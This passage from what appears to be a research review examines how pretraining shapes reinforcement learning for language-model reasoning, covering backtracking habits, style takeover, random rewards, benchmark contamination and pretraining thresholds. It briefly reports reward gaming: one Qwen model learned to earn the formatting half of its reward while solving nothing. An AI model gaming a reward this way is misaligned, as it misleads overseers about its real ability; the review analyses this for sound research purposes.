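| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

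On Countdown, examples with one backtrack gave much better results than direct solutions, which strongly supports the original finding. Qwen and Llama also scored almost the same after fine-tuning on direct solutions. This suggests that the gap between them in the first study had more to do with habits than with architecture.

But more backtracking was not always better. Qwen did worse on Countdown with three backtracks per example than with none, and both models did best on ARC-1D with none. One possible reason is that the examples in an ARC-1D puzzle often make the rule apparent, while a direct Countdown solution doesn't show how to find the first step.

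Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking. Their results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three puzzles, and Qwen's two zeros on Sudoku look more like failed training runs than part of a steady trend. The Sudoku results do show clearly why the starting model matters. When Qwen was trained with RL without preparatory fine-tuning, its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount it could earn for correct formatting alone.

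A more recent replication supports part of the original result. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained an unprimed Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown for 250 steps of PPO and reached about 58%. They also compared priming on two kinds of correct solutions to the same puzzles. In one, several imaginary characters discussed the puzzle and corrected each other, while in the other a single voice worked through it.

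After 150 steps of RL, Llama-3.2-3B reached 40% when primed with dialogues and about 18% when primed with monologues. Qwen also learned faster with dialogues, reaching 38% after 40 steps, compared with 28% with monologues. But unprimed Qwen eventually caught up with the dialogue-primed version, so priming sped up learning without raising the final score for a model that already had the habits. The monologues could include a check of the answer, so the two formats differed in more than whether they included checking. The benefit may have come from disagreement and changes of direction, or from something else about dialogue.

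Kim and colleagues also strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", while DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that had already learned to reason, was generating text. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four behaviours became more common. However, their statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the total effect to those behaviours. This suggests that the four behaviours only partly explain the improvement, although the estimate assumes that the labels are accurate and that no other common cause was left out.

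### Setting habits with the training prompt

A developer can also change what a model samples during RL by changing its instructions. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO five times. Each run put a different instruction before every problem. The table gives the average score over three mathematics benchmarks, one coding benchmark and one set of difficult science questions:

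| Instruction | Prompt only | After RL with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Make a plan | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Write code | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Recall relevant knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| List relevant examples | 26.1% | 47.6% |

The original model scored 40.6% without any of these instructions. None of them raised its average when used only at test time, but all five models improved after RL. The ranking of the five is uncertain because each model was run only once on each test, and every tuned model solved either five or six of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The study also has no RL run without an added instruction, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the prompts.

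The prompts had a clearer effect on style. For example, the planning prompt produced the most planning. But the model's existing tendencies sometimes overrode the prompt. With the coding prompt, Qwen often solved the problem in words and then added a code section stating that no code was needed. The model given the prompt asking for examples had the highest average score but listed examples less often than any of the others.

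Smaller-scale runs on other models went less well. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.9% to 24.5% with the thinking prompt and to 13.2% with the planning prompt. After the planning-prompt run, it solved none of the mathematics problems. Half of the reward was for correct formatting, and the model had learned to get that half without solving anything. Llama-3.1-8B started at 7.6% and reached only 10.3% with the thinking prompt and 9.4% with the planning prompt. An instruction seems to be a poor substitute for a habit when the model can't already follow the instruction well enough to get the reward for a correct answer.

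Because Taveekitworachai and colleagues used the same instruction in training and testing, it is also unclear whether the trained behaviour would persist without it.

### Are the habits necessary, and do they transfer?

Gandhi and colleagues describe the behaviours as necessary for a model to make good use of longer reasoning. Their experiments support the narrower claim that adding these behaviours is enough to bring Llama-3.2-3B up to Qwen's level on Countdown. The best evidence that they are necessary is that Qwen stopped exploring them and did worse after fine-tuning on examples with blank reasoning. But those examples taught it to skip reasoning altogether, so they removed much more than the four behaviours. On ARC-1D, both models scored above 90% after training on direct solutions, which is evidence against a general need for backtracking.

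RL may also bring out behaviours that a model doesn't usually show on a task. In *PersRM-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to judge which of two replies better matched a person's writing style. The researchers observed only one of the four behaviours, subgoal setting, after SFT alone, but all four after RL. This is weak evidence against the idea that the starting model must already have these behaviours, because Qwen models often check and backtrack on other tasks, and a behaviour missing from typical answers can still appear in a few of the many answers sampled during RL.

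It is also uncertain how backtracking helps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes evidence that reflection mainly confirms a model's existing answer, but that training on examples of reflection improves the model's first attempts. If so, priming may work partly by improving the first attempt, and the written corrections may matter less than they appear to.

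The behaviours are also hard to measure, because other language models do most of the counting. Kim and colleagues used the same labelling instructions with Gemini-2.5-Pro and compared its counts with a human's on 80 answers. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. The finding that RL strengthens verification and backtracking is therefore more reliable than the finding that it suppresses the other two.

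Researchers disagree about backward chaining in particular. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that it was the most common of the four behaviours in every version of their 7-billion-parameter model, whereas *AALC* (2025) drops it from the list as less relevant to mathematics. Counting methods also differ. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) assigns each step of an answer to exactly one category, while Gandhi and colleagues count each behaviour separately. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also found that how often a model used the four behaviours was a poor guide to its final score, so a high count before RL does not guarantee a good result.

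The evidence that these habits transfer to other tasks is weaker. The OpenWebMath experiment shows that habits learned from general mathematical text can help RL on Countdown, a number puzzle, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test the resulting models on anything else. Kim and colleagues primed models on Countdown dialogues and then used RL to teach them to tell true political headlines from fabricated ones. The primed models improved faster than unprimed ones, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialogue from that of fine-tuning on any worked solutions. *Learning When to Look* (2025) reports more of all four behaviours, and better results after RL, in a model that reasons about images. The model's preparatory training changed more than those behaviours, so they may not have caused the better results.

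*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions but raised it on arithmetic with altered rules. By default, the models backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic. The opening word alone, such as "Let" or "To", could determine which style of reasoning followed.

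## Which pretrained style of solution takes over

A model can solve a word problem in ordinary sentences or in a short program, and its pretraining data usually contains both styles. Checking and backtracking can appear in almost any style, but during RL one style tends to replace the others. Researchers need to know the pretraining data to find out what determines which style takes over. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of public datasets.

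### Three recognisable styles

Almost every mixture contained two collections of mathematical documents. To these, Zhao and colleagues added one or more sets of questions with worked answers. The three main sets have formats that a program can tell apart:

| Dataset | Question-answer pairs | Style of solution | Sign of the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function | The function's name, always the same |
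| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | A sentence, then a short Python program | Tags around the code |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Sentences and equations | No code in either of the other formats |

Suppose Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more. A TinyGSM answer is a function that repeats the question in a note at the top, stores each quantity in a named variable and returns 29. An OpenMathInstruct2 answer shows the calculation 18 / 2 + 20 = 29 in words and symbols. Answers that fit no other category were counted as natural language, so that category also included any prose solutions the model had learned from the mathematical documents.

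Zhao and colleagues then ran PPO on the GSM8K training questions for up to 10 passes (epochs). They checked answers written in code by running the code. Throughout training, they counted how often each style appeared in answers to the GSM8K test questions.

### One style replaces the others

By the end of the first epoch of reinforcement learning, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style functions. Most of its accuracy gain also came in that epoch. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training, and the loss of the other two styles is a plausible cause.

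Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some natural-language answers. Pass@1 ended up about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001. GRPO still converged on TinyGSM even with the stronger penalty. Whether a KL penalty preserves variety therefore depends on its size and on the algorithm.

The speed of the takeover also depends on the training method. In each round of expert iteration, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the latest model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the original base model on them. The model shifted only slightly towards one style, but it also improved less than with PPO. One model reached almost 60% on GSM8K with PPO and stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Zhao and colleagues suspect that going back to the base model each round slows the shift.

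### What decides the winner

RL can favour a less common style of solution if that style is right more often. Suppose a model writes 60 of 100 answers in style A and 30 in style B, and the other 10 are unusable. If A is right 10% of the time and B 40%, the model gets 6 correct answers from A and 12 from B. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average reward is 0.18 across all 100 answers, compared with 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B. RL therefore makes A rarer and B more common, even though the model started out using A twice as often.

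After pretraining on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, one 150-million-parameter model wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. Within an epoch of RL, it had switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. In most runs at this size, TinyGSM took over, and it was also the style with the highest accuracy after pretraining.

But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight passes, the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at the start. The starting shares were similar to those in the earlier run. The model finished with lower accuracy than the four-pass model and got worse near the end of training. The same reversal happened with GRPO.

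The simple calculation above can't explain this, because it assumes that each style's accuracy stays fixed while RL changes the shares. Four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 give 7.2 million examples, fewer than TinyGSM's 12.3 million, but eight passes give 14.4 million. Perhaps the extra passes made accuracy in the OpenMathInstruct1 style improve faster once RL began, though nobody has tested this.

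Which style takes over also depends on model size. With the same three datasets, the 1-billion-parameter model converged on natural language, although this was its rarest style before RL and TinyGSM was its most accurate. When the mixture contained TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 but not OpenMathInstruct2, the larger model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reach correct answers in words, while a smaller one relies on simple, predictable code. This is plausible, but it was not evident from the accuracies before RL. A developer who measures every style in the starting model can therefore make a reasonable guess about which will take over, but can't predict it reliably.

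RL also changes answers within the winning style. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one small model on TinyGSM alone, so it had no other style to switch to, and RL still raised its accuracy. Its functions also became more uniform. It copied the question more consistently, added fewer comments and settled on one kind of quotation mark. The choice of quotation mark can't improve the arithmetic, so that change probably happened because RL reinforces everything in a rewarded answer, useful or not.

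### From grade-school problems to competition mathematics

The gains were not limited to GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues tested the larger models on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The models had trained only on GSM8K questions during RL. The scores are for one attempt per problem:

| Pretraining sets | MATH-500 before RL | After | AIME before RL | After |
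|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% | 2.5% | 7.2% |

The gains were largest where the pretraining data included OpenMathInstruct2, which contains natural-language solutions to problems modelled on MATH. OpenMathInstruct1 also draws on MATH, but the model pretrained on the mixture with four passes over it gained no more than the model pretrained on TinyGSM alone. Having similar problems in the pretraining data was evidently not enough, and the style or quality of the solutions may also have mattered.

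RL on MATH's own training questions raised MATH-500 scores less than RL on the easier GSM8K questions. The model pretrained on all three sets reached 39.2% after RL on MATH and 43.8% after RL on GSM8K. This might mean that a small model learns more from problems it has a chance of solving, but the researchers reused the GSM8K settings without adjusting them for harder questions.

For the model pretrained on all three sets, pass@64 on the full AIME collection rose from 25.1% to 38.2%, so RL on easy problems widened its coverage of harder ones. But some of the older AIME problems may overlap with MATH. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, no model solved more than two with one attempt, before or after RL on GSM8K. Pass@64 on these recent problems rose after RL, but the measurements are too noisy to support a strong conclusion. One model, before RL, scored 0% in one evaluation and 10% in another.

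### Rewards that say nothing about correctness

If RL often works by making one existing style more common, a reward unrelated to correctness might sometimes promote a good style by accident. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported gains of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards. The first version of their paper gives these improvements on MATH-500:

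| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, training on a single problem | 26.0 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting only | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from true ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, reports that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

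Part of the improvement may come from a low starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard text around a user's question, substantially lowered the model's score. Much of the apparent gain from RL only raised the model to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same problem more generally by comparing the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardised results.

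A poor prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't account for why a random reward would move the model towards better answers. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this effect.

### Amplified code reasoning

A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so on its own, the increases and decreases it causes in each token's probability would cancel out over many updates. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping stops them from cancelling out.

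With a clipping limit of 20%, training stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its value at sampling, but can still lower it. Likewise, training stops lowering the probability once it is more than 20% below that value, but can still raise it. For a token that began at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token that began at 0.85, where the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit ever applies. Clipping therefore raises this token's probability on average, and common habits become more common even though the reward carries no information.

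Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with such code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that it moved together with accuracy during training. Code use could have caused the higher accuracy, or some other change could have caused both.

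Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They agree that it makes the model more confident and its outputs less varied under random rewards, but find that extra confidence alone is not enough to improve performance. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, they also object that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and that random rewards can also improve models outside the Qwen family.

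Their own explanation is that random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes in a strong model, so they do it less damage and it is more likely to improve. If a coin toss decides each reward, a model that is right 70% of the time has about 15 wrong answers rewarded for every 100 answers it gives, compared with about 45 for a model that is right 10% of the time.

### Memorised test problems

Another possibility is that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during pretraining and RL made it better at recalling the answers. To test this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the beginning of each problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question beginning "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" word for word and then solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question.

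Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the text exactly for 54.6% of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problems. This is very strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

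Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in Yue and colleagues' coverage experiments, completed the text of 4 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME when given 60% of it. Some of the base model's correct answers on that test may therefore have come from memory.

Contamination does not prove that recall caused the gains from random rewards. For a cleaner test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 or 10 steps. The answers had so many decimal places that the model almost never matched them exactly, so the true reward gave partial credit:

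r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right answer and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which mostly disappeared at 10 steps. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

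Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But besides being new to the model, long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 because it leaves little room for a useful choice between code and prose, and because the model starts out much less sure of its answers. By the clipping argument, random rewards should have less effect there even if no test problem had leaked.

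Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. After RL with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. Copying activity from the tuned model's middle layers into the original model restored much of the gain, and scaling particular neurons in those layers strengthened or weakened the effect.

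These experiments give stronger evidence for where the change happens than for the claim that it comes from memory. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, but RL could also have produced the correct answer by improving the model's reasoning or formatting. They attribute a small gain on LiveMathBench to better formatting, because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

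### Alignment between model and task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found cases where random rewards helped on problems the model had not seen, so memorisation is not necessary for random rewards to help. They propose that the effect depends on model–task alignment, meaning how well the starting model can already do the task, which they measure with pass@k.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics or logic puzzles and tested them on several benchmarks. KOR-Bench, one of the logic tests, contains problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete any of its Operation problems from a partial prompt, yet both often solved them when given several attempts. The table shows single-attempt scores on a few of the tests:

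| Test | Model | Alignment | Before RL | True rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | Strong | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| MATH-500 | Llama | Weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| KOR-Bench Operation | Qwen | Strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% |
| KOR-Bench Operation | Llama | Strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| KOR-Bench Logic | Qwen | Weak | 8.0% | 46.4% | 6.8% |
| KOR-Bench Logic | Llama | Weak | 28.8% | 34.4% | 23.6% |

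The Operation results are good evidence that memorisation is not the only cause. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8, and there was no sign that either model had seen the problems. True rewards worked better than random ones in every comparison, and only true rewards helped on the weakly aligned tests.

Alignment is a rougher guide than the table suggests. Qwen started at 45.2% on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks that Wu, Wang and colleagues class as weakly aligned, and random rewards lowered its score to 32.7%. It started much lower on Operation, which they class as strongly aligned. On SynLogic, another weakly aligned test, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2%. Pass@k also measures only how often a model can succeed, so alignment describes when random rewards tend to help but doesn't explain why. The same results would fit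 the idea that RL can make an existing style of solution more common.

### Different learning from identical answers

Comparisons between Qwen and Llama leave many differences uncontrolled. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. It tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorised.

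In ordinary RL, a better model also samples better answers, so it learns from different material. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write a fixed set of answers and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same answers, the same rewards and 500 updates, and repeated every combination 16 times:

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
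|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-trained checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* can't account for the difference in gains by itself, and something about the model being trained also matters.

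The gains behind these averages vary widely between runs, though. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 of the about 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The last row is better evidence, because no single run could have produced most of its total gain.

Mao and colleagues also trained a later mid-training checkpoint on prompts with random tokens in place of the question. It scored 20.5% before this training. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no measurement rose above 23%. An instruction can therefore bring out a useful way of answering even when there is no problem to solve, and chance rewards sometimes then strengthen it.

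These gains don't appear reliably across mid-training. With ordinary random-reward RL, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across 12 mid-training checkpoints, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. This may help reconcile the results with the earlier finding that OLMo 2 gained little from random rewards. Whether random rewards help can depend on the checkpoint, the task and chance variation between runs.

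### Controls for a claim that RL taught a skill

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since Qwen could recall some MATH-500 answers, use code more often on other problems and follow the expected format better on both kinds of problem.

Whichever explanation is right, a gain in one model family on an old benchmark does not by itself show that RL taught a skill, because the same gain could come from recall, formatting or a style the model already had. The problem is widespread, as 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family, using benchmarks newer than the model, checking for contamination, and including runs with random and format-only rewards.

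Training with random rewards shows how much of a gain depends on rewarding correct answers. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, true rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points on MATH-500. On KOR-Bench Logic, Qwen gained 38.4 points with true rewards and lost 1.2 with random ones, so nearly all of that gain depended on correct rewards.

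## How much pretraining a skill needs before reinforcement learning can extend it

To measure how much pretraining a model needs before RL can extend a skill, researchers have to change the pretraining and then repeat the RL, which is practical only with small models. Random rewards and newer benchmarks can't measure this, though they help to show whether RL has taught a model something. Zhang and colleagues ran such experiments with generated arithmetic problems, varying how hard the pretraining problems were and what they were about. Shen and colleagues used chess, varying the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

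### One calculation in two settings

The arithmetic models have 100 million parameters and the same architecture as Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues pretrained each one on 10 billion tokens of word problems with step-by-step solutions. The models trained on no other text, so all their abilities before RL came from data with known contents.

As mentioned earlier, a program can word the same graph of quantities and dependencies for different settings. Here is a small example:

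| Quantity | Rule | Zoo version | School version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 12 | Given | The zoo has 12 adult lions. | Westhaven has 12 primary schools. |
| B = 7 | A − 5 | It has 5 fewer elephant calves than adult lions. | It has 5 fewer high schools than primary schools. |
| C = 19 | A + B | (unstated) | (unstated) |
| D = 38 | 2 × C | The safari park has twice as many animals as the zoo. | Brightford has twice as many schools as Westhaven. |

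The answer to the question is D, which takes three operations to compute in either version. Neither version includes the fact that the total is A plus B, so the model has to supply that step itself.

A program checks the steps as well as the final number by turning a model's answer back into a graph and comparing it with the original. The model must include every quantity in the original graph, calculate each one from the right earlier quantities and get the right value. This check also rejects some valid shortcuts, such as 2 × 12 + 2 × 7 = 38, which skips the total C.

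### Difficulty and the edge of competence

For the difficulty experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, half of them with 8 to 10. They chose the test ranges based on which problems this model could solve within 128 attempts. It solved nearly all problems with up to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Problems with 11 to 14 operations are at the model's edge of competence, meaning that it usually fails them in one attempt but sometimes solves them when given many.

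They then ran GRPO from this model four times, with about 200,000 problems per run. Each run used a different range of difficulty:

| Operations in the RL problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Inside the pretrained range | Levelled off |
| 9 to 12 | Across its upper limit | Rose substantially |
| 11 to 14 | Just beyond it | Rose substantially |
| 17 to 20 | Far beyond it | Levelled off |

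None of the RL runs improved pass@128 on problems inside the pretrained range. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond that range. This run also increased the probability of correct solutions to problems with 15 to 20 operations more than any other run did, including the run on problems with 17 to 20.

Pass@128 was already close to 100% inside the pretrained range, so the lack of improvement there is only weak evidence that RL can't widen coverage. The results outside that range are more informative, because the same algorithm succeeded or failed from the same starting model depending only on the difficulty of the RL problems.

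The sampling limit described earlier suggests why training on problems at the edge of the model's ability works. With 1,024 problems per batch and six answers to each, if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem within 128 attempts, about 33 problems in the batch will have at least one correct answer to reinforce. A batch of much harder problems may have none.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* gives a theory of how progress spreads from easier problems to harder ones. When the training problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, improvement on easier ones makes slightly harder ones learnable, so training stays near the edge of what the model can do. When there is a large gap in difficulty, performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The gap between 10 and 17 operations may be large enough to cause this, in which case the reward on the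 hardest problems might have stayed flat because the run ended before the jump. The theory's main limitation, which also applies to the arithmetic problems, is that hard problems in practice can differ from easy ones in many ways besides length.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied how many pretraining problems were near the top of the pretrained range. More of these problems always gave a better final model, but RL contributed most when they made up 20% of pretraining, adding over 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The reward barely rose when pretraining included very few of them. RL also added less when there were many, because the model could already do much of what RL would have taught it. The pretraining mixture with the largest RL gain therefore does not give the best final model, and a large gain can be a sign of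 incomplete pretraining.

In these experiments the reward depended only on the final answer. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct steps, and report that this raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. *Reproduction logbook*, an entry in a reproducibility challenge for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, disputes this benefit. According to the logbook, the released results for the hardest problems show the share of shortcuts falling from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the reward, while pass@128 falls from 42.8% to 3.1% or 0.7%. If these figures are right, the model took fewer shortcuts when its steps were rewarded, but it could solve almost none of the hardest problems, even in 128 attempts. The logbook accepts five other claims from the paper. It relies heavily on the paper's own figures, data and checkpoints, so it is more a check for consistency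 than an independent replication.

### Carrying a skill into a new setting

The exposure experiment tested whether RL can extend a skill to a setting that was rare or absent in pretraining. In pretraining, the models trained on zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data and had only two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, both with 2 to 20 operations. To solve the longer school problems, a model had to combine the school vocabulary with procedures it had learned almost entirely from zoo problems.

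RL failed, and the reward did not rise, when simple school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. From 1% upwards, RL succeeded and raised pass@128 on school problems by up to 60 points. Lack of practice can't explain the failures, because every RL run included about 100,000 school problems. The models could not begin to learn from these problems without enough pretraining on simple ones.

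Two follow-up experiments changed the proportion of school problems in RL:

| School problems in pretraining | School share of RL problems | Gain on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | None |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Up to 60 points |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% or 1% | Minimal |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | More than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial |

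The gains of 60 and 76 points come from separate analyses. In the follow-up, raising the school share above 10% helped a little more. The third row qualifies the main result. A 1% school share in pretraining made the school problems learnable, but the longer procedures did not transfer to schools when RL used only zoo problems. The model also needed some school problems during RL. Learning them did not worsen its performance on zoo problems, even when all the RL problems were about schools.

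Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models copied the structure of zoo solutions. The models mostly did on school problems with up to 10 operations. On longer problems, the correct solutions had more new structures, especially when the model had trained on more school problems before RL.

### Whether 1% is a general threshold

The last row of the table is the best reason to doubt that 1% is a general threshold. With 0.1% exposure, RL failed when the school problems were all simple but produced substantial transfer when they covered the full range of lengths. The transfer in the second case required no school problems in RL. The content of the rare examples therefore matters as well as their number.

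The experiment also locates the threshold only roughly, because no run used a share between 0.1% and 1%, and it tested only one model size. A 1% share is still a substantial amount of practice in absolute terms. If the share refers to tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens, enough for at least 49,000 problems of the maximum length and many more short ones.

Research on factual knowledge suggests that the threshold would change with model size. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into other training data and tested how many facts the models learned. For a given mixture, accuracy stayed near zero until the model reached a critical size, then rose quickly to above 60%. This critical size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture. Accuracy also jumped when the share increased at a fixed model size, including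 in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At low shares, training for longer barely helped, even though it repeated each biography many more times. If reasoning skills behave the same way, a large model could need much less than 1%, while a very small one could need more. But recalling biographical facts is different from applying a known procedure to new words, and these experiments did not include RL.

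Released language models have also learned from all kinds of text how schools, zoos and shops are alike, whereas the arithmetic model in the 0% run had never trained on a sentence about schools. A released model could therefore need fewer school problems. However, the two settings in the experiment share exactly the same arithmetic, while moving from mathematics to contract law requires new facts and new kinds of inference. A small share of simple legal examples might teach the vocabulary but not the facts or the inference.

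Zhang and colleagues advise developers to cover basic skills broadly in pretraining, at about 1% of the corpus each, instead of concentrating on complex examples. The 1% figure can't be a requirement for every setting a general model has to handle, because a corpus has room for only 100 separate 1% shares. The advice about breadth has better support than the number. In string-rewriting experiments by Ni and colleagues, reinforcement learning also usually failed when pretraining contained no examples of the new task and helped when it contained some.

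### A complete training sequence for chess

Shen and colleagues varied the total amount of pretraining instead of the share given to one skill. They used chess, which suits this because a program can check every move exactly and human games are plentiful. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The games contain only moves, each written as four tokens for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check.

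Shen's team then used SFT to teach the models to reason in chess moves. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated several possible continuations. The team joined these into one long reasoning trace, then appended the continuation that a verifier, such as the chess engine Stockfish, rated best. After this training, a model writes out several lines of play before choosing a move.

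RL used GRPO with eight answers per puzzle. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the puzzle's only accepted solution, and 0 otherwise. The test set had 1,480 puzzles in five levels of difficulty, and none of its positions appeared in any training data. For the main analysis, Shen and colleagues used 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, with models of 20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters.

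### A formula for the returns to reinforcement learning

From these runs they derived a formula for pass@1 after RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the model's pass@1 on puzzles at the third and fourth levels of difficulty.
- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model did not train on.
- f(L) is the expected score after a fixed reference amount of RL.
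- N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens.
- C_RL is the computation spent on RL, in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and C_ref is the reference amount, set at 10²⁰ FLOPs.
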